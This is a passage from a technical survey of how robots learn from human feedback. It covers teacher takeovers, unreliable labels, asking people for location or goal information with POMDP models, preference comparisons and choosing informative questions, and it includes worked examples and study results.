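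The algorithm turns this feedback into constraints on the robot's action values. Actions the teacher permits must score on the good side of a threshold, and actions that provoked a takeover must score on the bad side. During a recovery, the teacher's own actions must be the preferred ones. The method aims only for acceptable behaviour, because learning the best action in every situation would require asking the teacher in every situation. In tests with a simulated and a real car, the robot learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples, or about a minute of human driving.

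*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates the two sources of information that Spencer and colleagues combine: the fact that a takeover happened and the corrected behaviour that followed. *MILE* (2025) adds a model of why a teacher does or doesn't step in, where earlier methods used constraints or hand-chosen weights. According to a project summary from the University of Southern California, the method reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of learning in a test where a physical robot had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole.

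Data from real teachers suggest that people do not always approve of the current action when they choose not to take over. *Q-OIL* (2026) compared moments when people intervened with moments when they did not, and found that the robot's action was about equally good in both. Recent progress was a better way to tell the two apart, because people stepped in after the robot had stopped getting closer to success or had moved further from it. A teacher watching the corridor robot pace might allow the first step back and take over on the third lap. An algorithm that treats every moment without a takeover as approval would record the first two laps as good behaviour.

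### Gestures without an agreed meaning

The methods so far assume that the meaning of the two keys is known. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) lets the teacher instruct the robot with her own gestures. The robot recognises a gesture as an instruction but doesn't know which action it refers to.

The robot learns what a gesture means by doing the task. Suppose the teacher raises her left hand in cells 0 and 2 of the corridor. If moving forward from cell 0 is better than expected, the robot becomes more likely to read the gesture as "forward", and it can use that reading in cell 2 before it has tried anything there. Its experience in every state with the same gesture shapes how it reads that gesture. In simulations and on a real robot, Najar and colleagues found that this sped up learning and reduced the number of signals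 the teacher had to send. The robot still needs a programmed reward or "right" and "wrong" feedback to tell which reading works.

### A teacher who is usually wrong

Labels from a teacher who is right only 20 per cent of the time are as useful as those from a teacher who is right 80 per cent of the time, provided that Advise uses the correct value of C. With C = 0.2, two net "right" labels lower the probability that the action is optimal to 0.06. If Advise instead assumes C = 0.8, the expected Δ after ten of her labels for the optimal action is 2 − 8 = −6, which gives that action a probability of about 0.0002 of being optimal. Further labels from her would be expected to lower this probability even more.

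COACH has no parameter for the teacher's reliability. If each signal has the correct sign with probability C, the average update is 2C − 1 times what it would be with a perfect teacher. It is 60 per cent of full size at C = 0.8, zero at 0.5, and in the wrong direction below that. I-SABL can estimate how rarely a teacher punishes, but the designer fixes the error rate ε beforehand, so it can't learn that she is usually wrong.

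With two actions and no other information, a robot cannot tell a reliable teacher who wants it to go forward from an unreliable one who wants it to go back, because both produce the same labels. A programmed reward could let the robot tell them apart. Griffith and colleagues leave estimating C during learning to future work.

Loftin and colleagues' teachers gave the wrong explicit feedback only 3 to 9 per cent of the time, so teachers who are mostly wrong may be rare, but a teacher who is consistently wrong in one place is more plausible. Sophie's teachers often meant a reward for the next action, which would label the robot's previous action "right". All the formulas above treat mistakes as independent, but Cederborg and colleagues point out that someone who misjudges a particular move once may well misjudge it again, in which case repeated feedback cannot correct the error.

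### When the goal moves

A label records which action was right in a cell, but not why. Suppose a 30-cell corridor has its charging dock at the far end, and the teacher has given the forward action ten more "right" labels than "wrong" ones in every cell. If she moves the dock to the near end, Advise needs ten "wrong" labels in each cell, 300 in total, just to return to even odds. A robot that had learned where the reward was could plan a new route after finding the dock once.

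COACH does not count old labels, but a policy that strongly favours one action is still slow to change. If the robot goes forward with probability 0.99, punishing that move shifts the preference by 0.01 × α, compared with 0.5 × α when both actions are equally likely. Najar and colleagues predicted this difficulty but did not test it.

Loftin and colleagues' grid-world learner can recover more easily because its 192 hypotheses are about goals and obstacles. A "wrong" label in any cell counts against every goal for which that move would have been right. The teacher's new feedback must still outweigh the old evidence, but she can give it anywhere in the corridor, and the learner can then work out the new route for all 30 cells at once. This works only if the designer included the new goal among the hypotheses and the learner knows how its actions change the state.

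## Asking where the robot is

Praise for the right action is little use to a robot that doesn't know which state it is in. If two junctions look the same and the teacher has approved a left turn at one of them, the robot still has to work out whether it is at that junction. It can ask where it is, then use a reply such as "you are in the east corridor" to update its belief and plan its own route, even though the reply doesn't recommend an action.

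The models below all treat the question as a POMDP action and the reply as an observation. They differ mainly in their assumptions about the person who replies.

### A teacher who always knows

Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007), in *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, made the simplest assumption, that the robot gets no observations except from an oracle. The robot can consult the oracle from any state and learn its exact state for a fixed penalty. The oracle may be a person or a very accurate sensor. At each step, the robot either asks the oracle or takes an ordinary action.

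Because asking and acting are separate, the robot can compare them directly. Let V(s) be the best return from state s for a robot that always sees its state, and Q(s, a) the return if it takes action a first. For a belief b and a price λ, a simple comparison is

value of asking = Σ b(s) · V(s) − λ

value of acting = max over a of Σ b(s) · Q(s, a)

Suppose the robot is at one of two identical junctions, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. One needs a left turn and the other a right turn. The correct turn earns 10 and the wrong one −10. A robot that knew its junction would earn 10, while one that bets on the more likely junction earns 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 on average. The value of information is the difference, 5, so the robot should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 5.

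In longer tasks this comparison is only approximate, because V and Q assume that the robot will see its state without asking from the next step on. *An approximate algorithm for solving oracular POMDPs* (2008) reports that JIV, an early method for weighing asking against acting, was efficient but rarely found the best policy. Its successor, LAJIV, looks further ahead. Fleming and Brunskill study a similar choice for agents that are still learning what their actions do. They give medical tests as an example of exact but costly observations.

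### Availability, accuracy, location and price

An office worker may be out, busy or mistaken. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, replaced the oracle with the people who already work in the robot's building. Their model is the human observation provider POMDP, or HOP-POMDP. Each possible teacher has a fixed location, and the robot can ask her only when it is there. For the teacher in state s, the model also has an availability αₛ, which is the probability that she replies at all, an accuracy ηₛ, which is the probability that her reply is correct if she gives one, and a price λₛ:

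P(no reply | s, ask) = 1 − αₛ

P(correct reply | s, ask) = αₛ · ηₛ

P(wrong reply | s, ask) = αₛ · (1 − ηₛ)

Asking a question doesn't change the robot's location. The robot loses λₛ in reward only if the person being asked replies, because Rosenthal and colleagues assume that a person who ignores a question was not bothered by it.

The robot doesn't know for certain whom it is asking, since that depends on its location. If nobody replies, the robot is more likely to be outside the office of someone who is often away, so silence is also evidence of where it is.

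### When the less available teacher is worth more

Rosenthal and colleagues tested the model on a task with five states. From state 1, action B leads to state 2 with probability 0.75 and to state 3 with probability 0.25, while action C reverses these probabilities. The robot cannot see which state it has reached. The correct next action is C in state 2 and B in state 3. The correct action gives a reward of 10, and the wrong one gives −10. Each of these two states has a teacher, and a reply from either teacher reduces the reward by 1. In one of the tests, the teacher's availability was 0.7 in state 2 and 0.4 in state 3.

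Starting with C has a higher expected reward than starting with B, although B usually leads to the more available teacher. Rosenthal and colleagues do not publish these expected rewards, but they follow from the transitions and rewards above if every reply is correct, the robot asks once and there is no discounting.

| First action | More likely state | Probability of a reply | Probability of the wrong ending | Expected reward with asking | Expected reward without asking |
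|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 (availability 0.7) | 0.625 | 0.150 | 6.375 | 5 |
| C | 3 (availability 0.4) | 0.475 | 0.075 | 8.025 | 5 |

After C, the robot acts as if it were in state 3 unless a reply corrects it. It goes wrong only if it is really in state 2 and the teacher there is silent, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. After B, it goes wrong if it is really in state 3 and gets no reply, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. A wrong ending earns 20 less than the right one, so the expected reward after C is 10 − 20 × 0.075 − 0.475 = 8.025. The less available teacher, in state 3, matters little after C because the robot would usually have guessed correctly there anyway. The more available teacher is in state 2, where the robot needs correcting.

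The teachers' accuracy can change whether the robot should ask. Suppose both teachers are right 80 per cent of the time, and a wrong reply names the other state. After B, a reply of "state 3" raises the probability of state 3 only from 0.25 to 0.43. The robot would still act as if it were in state 2, so no reply could change its choice, and asking lowers the expected reward from 5 to 4.375. After C, asking still raises the expected reward to 6.125.

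The model's lack of a penalty for unanswered questions matters less here. If the robot received a penalty of 1 for every question, answered or not, the values with perfect replies would be 6 after B and 7.5 after C.

Rosenthal and colleagues also modelled part of their own building as a network of 60 places, 37 of them offices, using availability data from a study of 78 offices. The reward was 100 for reaching the laboratory and −1 for each reply. The best policy they computed took a longer route past people who were more often available, instead of the shortest path. They conclude that more trips would succeed this way, but give no success rates for the two routes.

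### Learning who replies

A new robot doesn't know who is usually in, so it has to learn those probabilities. Earlier methods for learning a POMDP's probabilities kept many candidate models and asked an oracle for the true state whenever the models led to different actions. Rosenthal and colleagues say these methods had to compute policies between a thousand and a million times, even for problems about as small as theirs.

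Their own algorithm, LM-HOP, keeps a single model and needs no oracle. The robot sometimes acts at random to gather data and otherwise follows its current policy. After each question it updates its estimate of every teacher's availability, in proportion to its belief that it was in her state. In run t, the rule is

after a reply: α̂ₛ ← (1 − b(s)/t) · α̂ₛ + b(s)/t

after silence: α̂ₛ ← (1 − b(s)/t) · α̂ₛ

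The robot estimates accuracy in a similar way, by comparing replies with its belief. Computing a new policy is slow, so the robot does this only when a statistical test finds that the replies no longer fit the model. For example, with a modelled availability of 0.7, the robot expects 35 replies to 50 questions. It keeps its policy if it gets 29 replies, but computes a new one if it gets 28, because the test finds that too far from 35.

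In the five-state task, Rosenthal and colleagues set the initial availability estimates for both teachers to 0. The estimates reached 67 per cent for the teacher whose true availability was 70 per cent, and 41 per cent for the teacher whose true availability was 40 per cent. LM-HOP computed a new policy 20 to 30 times when it learned only availability, and 30 to 40 times when it learned accuracy as well.

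The estimates may never become exact, because the robot can attribute silence to the wrong teacher. Suppose in run 10 both estimates are 0.5, and the robot takes action B but ends up in state 3, where nobody replies. Its belief is still 0.75 for state 2, so the estimate for the teacher in state 2 falls to 0.4625, while the estimate for the teacher in state 3, who was silent, falls only to 0.4875. Mistakes like this move the two estimates closer together. The reported errors are in that direction, though they are small.

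The robot also earns less reward while it is learning. LM-HOP earned 3.021 per run on average, compared with 5.577 for the best policy given the true availabilities and accuracies. A robot that only explored earned −0.215, and one that always followed its current policy earned 4.742. Rosenthal and colleagues claim in their introduction that LM-HOP earns more than either alternative, but these averages contradict that. They prefer LM-HOP because the robot that never explored did very badly when it first chose the path with lower availability. They do not give the settings behind the averages, so the 5.577 is not directly comparable with the 8.025 calculated above.

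LM-HOP needed 1,000 to 2,000 runs to come close to the true values. A delivery robot that made ten trips a day would take more than three months to complete that many, and by then people may have changed offices.

### Why asking again doesn't help

A robot can reduce random sensor noise by taking several readings. If each reading is correct with probability 0.8 and the errors are independent, a majority of three is correct with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90. Asking a teacher three times helps less, because a teacher who has misread the room number will probably give the same wrong answer each time. If the teacher is right 80 per cent of the time and always repeats the first answer, the three replies together are still right only 80 per cent of the time. But a robot that starts with even odds between two rooms and treats the three matching replies as independent becomes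 98 per cent sure of the answer.

In *Diagnose and Decide*, Amato and Brunskill study tests that always return the same result, and point out that each needs to be performed only once. Rosenthal and colleagues likewise assume that a person asked the same question again will give the same answer. If the policy calls for a question and the teacher is unavailable, their robot takes the best action other than asking.

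Without this rule, the planner would wrongly calculate a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 in the five-state task, on the basis that the robot could repeat the question without penalty until someone replied. At an empty office, the robot would wait outside the door indefinitely.

A designer could instead add to the hidden state whether each person is in today. An unanswered question would then lower both the robot's belief that the office is occupied and the value of asking there again. This makes planning much harder, because 37 offices, each occupied or empty, have about 137 billion combinations. Asking someone else is often more practical, because a second person is less likely to make the same mistake, but the robot may have to travel to find one.

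### Predicting who will help

A single availability number also doesn't show why a person failed to respond. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) separates how helpful a person generally is from how busy she is at the moment. In an online game, 140 people played an office computer technician while a mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. Of 1,260 requests, people ignored 45.3 per cent, declined 21.3 per cent and helped correctly with 29.3 per cent. The remaining responses were mistakes, such as saying yes and then leaving the robot straight away.

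Nanavati and colleagues fitted this model to the data:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), with f = h − 0.05 − 5.90 · busyness − 8.60 · busyness · frequency

Busyness is the least time the person needs to reach her next task divided by the time she has to get there, and is 0 when she is on a break. Frequency is the share of the robot's last five encounters with her in which it asked for help. The hidden number h is her own helpfulness, which averages 0 across people with a standard deviation of about 2.4. The table applies the formula to a robot that has asked for help in two of the last five encounters.

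| Person | On a break | Busyness 1/7 | Busyness 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation less helpful than average | 8% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Average | 49% | 20% | 4% |
| One standard deviation more helpful than average | 92% | 74% | 32% |

Frequent requests made busy people less likely to help but had no significant effect on people with free time. A question can therefore make a busy person less willing to answer later ones, which casts doubt on the HOP-POMDP's assumption that an ignored question carries no penalty.

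The robot holds a belief about each person's h and updates it after every request, so it may ask a stranger partly to find out how helpful she is. The model mispredicted 22 per cent of responses, so Nanavati and colleagues slowed the belief update to keep the robot from concluding that someone is unhelpful after one refusal.

They then tested the robot with 100 people in the same virtual office. The robot received a reward of 1 for each correct room and lost 0.2 for each question, whether or not the person helped. Its average reward was 2.74 with the full model, compared with 1.87 for a version that ignored individual differences and 1.80 for one that ignored busyness and frequency. With the full model, the robot asked 7.8 questions, fewer than the 9.6 and 10.4 asked by the other two versions, but received slightly more help.

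The test made the robot unusually dependent on people, because without help it picked one of 31 rooms at random. The robot was also given exact information about how busy each person was, which a real robot would have to estimate from signs such as walking speed or a calendar. Nanavati and colleagues warn that a robot that learns who is helpful will keep asking the same people, and that women might end up with more of this work because others often expect them to be more helpful.

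### Questions about something other than the robot

A robot can also ask about other hidden parts of the state, such as what the teacher wants. In *HARPS* (Human-Assisted Robotic Planning and Sensing), Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021) criticise oracular POMDPs and HOP-POMDPs for offering only one question, about the robot's own location. Their system lets a simulated drone ask about a moving target it is trying to catch.

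The teacher watches the area through cameras and draws labeled regions, such as "farm", on a map. Each drawing adds new questions, such as "Is the target north of the farm?", and a formula for the probability of a "yes" given the target's position. The teacher can answer yes or no, say that she doesn't know, or not answer. The drone can move and ask in the same step. It receives a reward of −1 for each question and 100 for catching the target.

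Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.3 to the target being north of the farm, and the teacher, who is right 90 per cent of the time, replies "no". If we treat the boundary as sharp, the probability falls to 0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.05. Silence would leave it at 0.3, because HARPS assumes that the teacher is equally likely to reply wherever the target is. In the HOP-POMDP, silence was informative only because availability varied with location.

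In a study with 36 people, Burks and colleagues compared three arrangements, each with a 15-minute limit. The drone caught the target in 78 per cent of runs when people could only answer questions, 89 per cent when they could only volunteer information, and 97 per cent when they could do both. Without a person, it succeeded in just under half of 40 runs (the article gives 45 per cent in a table and 47.5 per cent in the text). All three arrangements clearly beat the drone alone, but volunteering led to only four more captures than answering (32 against 28), which is weak evidence that volunteered information is better.

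People answered 57 per cent of the questions on average, and some said they had trouble noticing the drone's questions. Those who gave more accurate information caught the target faster, but the share of questions people answered showed no clear trend with capture time. One person who answered only 31 per cent caught the target in 188 seconds. Burks and colleagues conclude that the quality of answers matters more than their number.

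They also describe a participant who knowingly gave the drone false information to steer it away from a town it kept returning to. She used an observation as a command, much as Sophie's teachers used rewards to suggest the next action. This worked in that run, but the belief update could not represent this use of an observation. A true report that the target was not in the town would have had the same effect.

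### Passers-by and remote supervisors

Availability can be extremely low when the robot asks strangers. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed what looked like a delivery robot, secretly controlled by researchers, on a university campus. It stopped at a puddle full of leaves and opened a pair of eyepieces. Anyone who looked inside saw a picture of the puddle and a request for help. In 15.5 hours, passers-by helped 29 times. Yu and colleagues' estimate of foot traffic implies that about 13,000 people went past, so the robot got help roughly once for every 450 people.

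The request was deliberately discreet, and a spoken question might have drawn more replies. The interviews are more useful for modelling why people don't respond. Of 21 people who noticed the robot and walked on, nine had not realised that it needed help and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew that it was in difficulty but did not help, mostly because the robot belonged to someone else or because they felt unqualified. A clearer signal could help those who had not realised the robot needed help, but would do little to change the mind of someone who thinks it rude to touch the robot. A model that represents availability as a single number cannot distinguish between these reasons.

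Most of the people who helped spoke to the robot. Some told it that the path was safe, which is information about the state, while others told it to keep going, which is advice about the action. A HOP-POMDP can represent only replies that give information about the state.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) studied supervisors who had agreed to help but had other work to do. Twenty people each supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking its photographs of objects. When the robot got stuck, they could mark a point on the map for it to walk to. They gave the robot a waypoint rather than a report of its state, but it still faced a POMDP because it could not observe whether help would be useful at that moment.

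The robot used 134 recorded simulation runs to learn when to ask and to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much would follow from help. In 10-minute sessions, it sent 10.7 alerts on average and explored 678 square metres. It sent 17.0 alerts and explored 596 square metres under a fixed rule that triggered an alert whenever it stopped moving or found nothing new for 10 to 12 seconds. With no alerts, it explored 569 square metres. Participants reported the lowest workload with the learned policy. Most participants were novices, and the study covered only one environment.

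Jiang and colleagues treat unanswered alerts differently from both earlier models. During training, the robot received +1 for an unanswered alert if it stayed stuck and −1 if it got moving by itself. It therefore learned to ask whenever it needed help, even if nobody was likely to come. That suits a supervisor whose job is to respond, but in an office the robot could keep calling for help when nobody is there.

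## Asking what the goal is

Even when a robot's location is known exactly, it can fetch the wrong thing if it is uncertain what its teacher wants. The hidden part of the POMDP state is then the teacher's goal, and the robot uses her answers to update its belief about it. *Modeling and Solving Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks Using POMDPs*, by Gopalan and Tellex, describes a robot that helps a parent change a child's diaper. The robot can't observe whether the child has a rash or what the parent is trying to do, so it holds a belief about both.

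A goal often stays the same for the whole task, so one good answer about it can remain useful until the end, whereas the robot's location changes whenever it moves.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected reward of deciding after an answer, minus the expected reward of deciding now. For a belief b over goals g, possible answers o and a reward R(a, g) for taking action a when the goal is g, it equals

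Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ Σ b(g | o) · R(a, g) − maxₐ Σ b(g) · R(a, g)

Here b(g | o) is the belief after answer o, and the inner sums run over the goals. If this value exceeds the cost of the question, the robot should ask it, as at the two identical junctions.

Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.7 that the teacher wants her cup and with probability 0.3 that she wants her bowl. Bringing the right object gives a reward of 10, bringing the wrong one gives 0, and asking a question carries a penalty of 1. If the robot acts at once, it brings the cup and its expected reward is 7. If it asks first and gets a perfect answer, it brings the right object and receives 10 − 1 = 9. The value of information is 10 − 7 = 3, which is greater than the penalty for asking.

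Now suppose her answers are right 90 per cent of the time. She says "cup" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which raises the probability of the cup to 0.95. Otherwise she says "bowl", which raises the probability of the bowl from 0.3 to 0.79. Either way, the robot brings what she named and is right 90 per cent of the time, so the expected total is 9 − 1 = 8.

If the answer has reliability r, a robot that follows it has an expected reward of 10r − 1, which is more than 7 only if r is above 0.8. Between 0.7 and 0.8, the answer "bowl" still changes what the robot does, but the expected improvement is less than the 1 deducted for asking. Below 0.7, the cup remains more likely even after she says "bowl", so no answer can change the robot's choice and the value of information is 0.

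How reliable answers must be to justify asking also depends on the penalty for a wrong choice. If choosing the wrong object lost 10 points instead of earning 0, acting at once would earn only 4 points on average, and the robot should ask if answers were more than 75 per cent reliable. With the original scoring, if the robot were already 95 per cent sure that the goal was the cup, even a perfect answer would add only 0.5 points on average, too little to justify asking.

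### Which object do you want?

In *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, Whitney, Rosen and colleagues applied this reasoning to a robot that stands at a table and hands people the objects they ask for. In their model, the FETCH-POMDP, the robot cannot directly observe which object the person wants. It can choose an object, which ends the exchange, point at one and ask "this one?", or wait for the person to say more. It receives a reward of 10 for the right object and −12.5 for a wrong one, and loses 6 for each question and 1 for each wait.

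The person's request provides evidence about which object they want, even before the robot asks a question. Each object has a list of words that people might use for it, and a pointing gesture raises the probability of objects close to its direction, with a typical error of about 9 degrees. After the robot asks a question, the model gives a word such as "yes" a probability of 0.99 if the robot has pointed at the wanted object and 0.01 if it has not. These probabilities are reversed for "no".

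If someone asks for a spoon and there are two identical ones, choosing at random has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12.5 = −1.25. Asking about one of them first has an expected reward of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 12.5 − 6, or about 3.8. Ignoring the option of waiting, the robot should ask when its better guess has a probability below about 0.72. A "no" is as useful as a "yes" here because it raises the probability of the other spoon to 0.99.

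Sixteen people each made 54 requests for one of six objects: two bowls, two markers and two spoons. Half of the participants stood 3.2 metres away from the objects, with identical ones side by side, so neighbouring objects were about 3 degrees apart. The other half stood close to objects that were well spread out. Whitney and colleagues compared their model with a robot that never asked questions and with one that always asked at least one and kept asking until its confidence reached 95 per cent.

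In the crowded layout, the FETCH-POMDP was 11.1 per cent more accurate than the robot that never asked, and not significantly slower. In the spread-out layout, all three robots were right more than 97 per cent of the time, and the FETCH-POMDP was 3.3 seconds faster per request than the robot that always asked.

Whitney and colleagues had expected the robot that always asked to be the most accurate in the crowded layout, but it did slightly worse on average than the FETCH-POMDP, although the difference could be due to chance. The speech recogniser sometimes transcribed "yes" as "hand", so each extra question was another opportunity for error. The 0.99 in the model describes a cooperative person, but the robot's microphone and software can still introduce errors into the answer. The researchers based the model's values, including the −6, on the number of seconds each action took, then tuned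 them until the robot was fast and accurate. The −6 therefore doesn't measure how much a question bothers people.

Spoken answers also make planning harder because there is no limit to what a person might say. The FETCH-POMDP looks only two actions ahead and samples ten possible replies at each step. Gopalan and Tellex found that an existing planner, POMCP, acted at random when it received a sentence its simulator had never produced. Their version weights each simulated state by how probable the sentence would be in that state, so an unfamiliar sentence can still change the belief.

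### Comparing two behaviours

A teacher can't always point to what she wants. If she cares about how a robot moves, it can show her two clips and ask which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such comparisons to train neural-network reward models. They used the logistic choice formula that Pref-GUIDE later applied to pairs of scores. If the total predicted reward of clip A is d points higher than that of clip B, then

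P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. The predicted probability therefore never exceeds 0.95, which limits the damage from a careless answer.

People compared clips of one or two seconds, usually taking 3 to 5 seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated control tasks. With 900 comparisons from the researchers, a simulated one-legged robot learned in under an hour to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward.

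Christiano and colleagues prevented the ends of episodes from revealing the goal. If a run stops whenever a robot falls over, the algorithm can learn something about falling without any comparison. They replaced these endings with penalties or, in the Atari games, hid them from the agent, which turned each game into a continuing task. They also needed to keep asking for comparisons during training. When they collected all the simulated answers at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

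The choice formula also gives the reliability of an answer. Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.7 that the teacher wants it to be fast and with probability 0.3 that she wants it to be gentle, with the same rewards as for the cup and bowl. It shows her a fast clip and a gentle one. If the clip that suits her is better by 2 points of total reward, she picks it with probability 0.88, and the question is worth asking. If it is better by only 1 point, the probability is 0.73, and the question is not worth asking. The clips must differ by at least 1.4 points for her answer to reach the 80 per cent reliability that makes asking worthwhile.

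### Choosing the next question

A robot can choose the question that would remove the most uncertainty. Volume removal does this by looking for the pair of clips whose comparison should rule out the most candidate reward functions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed that this method can choose clips that people can't tell apart. If a robot knows only that the preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, volume removal would have the robot ask whether the teacher prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but nobody can see the difference. The researchers also proved that a pair of identical clips achieves the highest possible score. The method works in practice only because the search usually settles on another pair.

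Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the largest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | ω)

ω is a list of weights that says how much the teacher cares about each feature of a clip, such as its speed, and the robot holds a belief over possible lists. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which for a two-way choice runs from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for even odds. H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what she will say. The average is over the robot's belief and measures how unsure she would be herself, given what she wants. For identical clips, both quantities are 1 bit and the gain is 0. If half the candidates make her certain to pick one clip and half make her certain to pick the other, the gain is 1 bit. Volume removal gives these two questions the same score.

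Information gain is not the same as the value of information, as the cup and bowl show:

| Reliability of the answer | Information gain (bits) | Value of information | Expected reward after paying 1 to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.88 | 3 | 9 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 2 | 8 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 1 | 7 |
| 75% | 0.16 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 65% | 0.06 | 0 | 6 |

At 65 per cent the robot still learns something, but not enough to make it bring the bowl. Information gain is easier to compute, because the robot doesn't have to work out what it would do after each answer. It suits a robot that will use the reward function for many later tasks, but it may lead a robot with only one errand to ask about details that don't affect that errand.

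The same applies to the stopping rule that Bıyık and colleagues derive. The robot subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's information gain and stops when the result is negative for every question. They prove that this rule is optimal for maximising information minus penalties. The designer must decide how many bits a minute of the teacher's time is worth.

Choosing the best single question each time is also a compromise, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. If the set of possible questions is finite, a robot that chooses this way gathers at least 90 per cent as much information as it would from the best sequence, provided that it can ask roughly 2.3 times as many questions.

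In simulations of four tasks, questions chosen by information gain led to faster learning of the reward function than questions chosen by volume removal. In the experiments with people, 15 participants compared simulated driving and throwing behaviours, and 12 compared the movements of a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the resulting behaviour. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantage, but in the same four environments, so it adds little evidence about other tasks.

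The teacher can also give a third answer, "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model it with a threshold δ, the smallest difference she notices. With δ = 1, she gives this answer 46 per cent of the time when the clips are equally good. In simulation, the option reduced wrong answers and helped both methods.

Christiano and colleagues used a rougher rule. They trained several reward models and asked about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement can mean that an answer would be informative, but it can also mean that the clips are hard to judge. They named the expected value of information as the better criterion and left it for later work.

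### When the order of events matters

Short clips cannot show whether a robot has set a table in the right order. The plate may have to go down before the bowl, but the finished table looks the same in either order, so a reward that depends only on the current state cannot distinguish them. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) gives the robot a probability distribution over possible rules for the whole sequence, written in linear temporal logic. A rule can require that something always holds, that it eventually happens, or that one thing does not happen until another has.

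In their example, the robot considers two rules:

- The strict rule, with probability 0.3, is never to place the fork, to place the bowl eventually, and not to place the bowl until the plate is down.
- The loose rule, with probability 0.7, omits the condition about the plate.

The teacher can demonstrate the task or judge a complete run by the robot as acceptable or not. A demonstration counts in favour of every rule it satisfies, and each extra condition in a rule doubles that rule's weight, because a run is less likely to satisfy more conditions by accident. If the teacher places the plate and then the bowl, both rules fit, but the strict one's weight doubles relative to the other's, and its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.46. After three such demonstrations it is 0.77. If she simply likes to start with the plate, each demonstration makes the robot assign a higher probability to a condition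 that isn't part of the task.

The robot can correct this with one question. It places only the bowl and asks the teacher whether the run is acceptable. The run is acceptable only under the loose rule, so her answer nearly settles which rule is correct. Shah and colleagues have the robot perform the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 0.5. This maximises information gain if the teacher never errs, because her verdicts then add no uncertainty of their own. They assume that she never errs, which is risky because a single mistaken verdict would nearly eliminate the correct rule.

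In simulation, two demonstrations followed by such questions brought the belief closer to the true rule than an equal number of runs that were all demonstrations. In the user study, 27 people taught a robot arm to set a table with up to five objects, using two demonstrations and three questions. Every robot then set the table correctly in three test runs. The most probable rule was exactly right for 14 of the 21 people who taught the task with a fixed order, but for only two of the six who taught the task in which the knife and fork were optional. A robot with an overly strict rule can still pass the test, because obeying an unnecessary condition is not a mistake. The user study had no group that taught by demonstration alone, so the evidence that asking helps comes from the simulation.

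### Questions about examples and questions about features

A teacher who rejects a whole run doesn't say which part was wrong, but the robot could ask, "Does the plate have to come first?" Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) call this a feature question in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*. They compared it with label questions, in which the robot performs the task and asks if that was right, and demonstration questions, in which it sets up a situation and asks the teacher to take over.

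In a study of what people ask when they are learning, 12 participants watched videos of four abstract tasks, such as stacking coloured circles as if making a sandwich. They asked about 41 questions each. Of these questions, 82 per cent concerned features, and 81 per cent called for a yes or no. People often held up an object or acted out a movement while asking, so they didn't have to describe an angle or a grip in words.

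In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink, and then answered two questions about each skill.

| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | "Can I pour at different heights?" |
| Share of people's own questions | 14% | 4% | 82% |
| Participants who ranked it smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
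| Participants who ranked it easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Seconds for the robot to ask | 14.1 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Seconds for the person to answer | 3.3 | 24.1 | 7.2 |

The ranking for smartness was statistically significant, but the ranking for ease was not. The average answer time for feature questions falls to 4.1 seconds if a few people who did not understand the robot at first are excluded. Each kind of question was asked about only one skill, and the researchers had scripted all six questions. The experiment therefore shows how people judge such questions and how long they take to answer them, but not how much a robot learns from the answers.

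A "yes" can also depend on an unstated condition. One participant approved a way of pouring cereal but said in the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots learn to interpret answers such as "sometimes". They also suggest using feature questions most of the time. They note that these are the hardest questions to generate automatically, because the robot must describe a feature in a way the teacher recognises.

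How often to ask is a separate problem. In an experiment reported in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), people considered a robot more intelligent and easier to teach when it asked questions. But *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* cites evidence that constant questions make the interaction unpleasant, and that it may be better to let the teacher decide when the robot can ask.

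### Preferences in the teacher's own words

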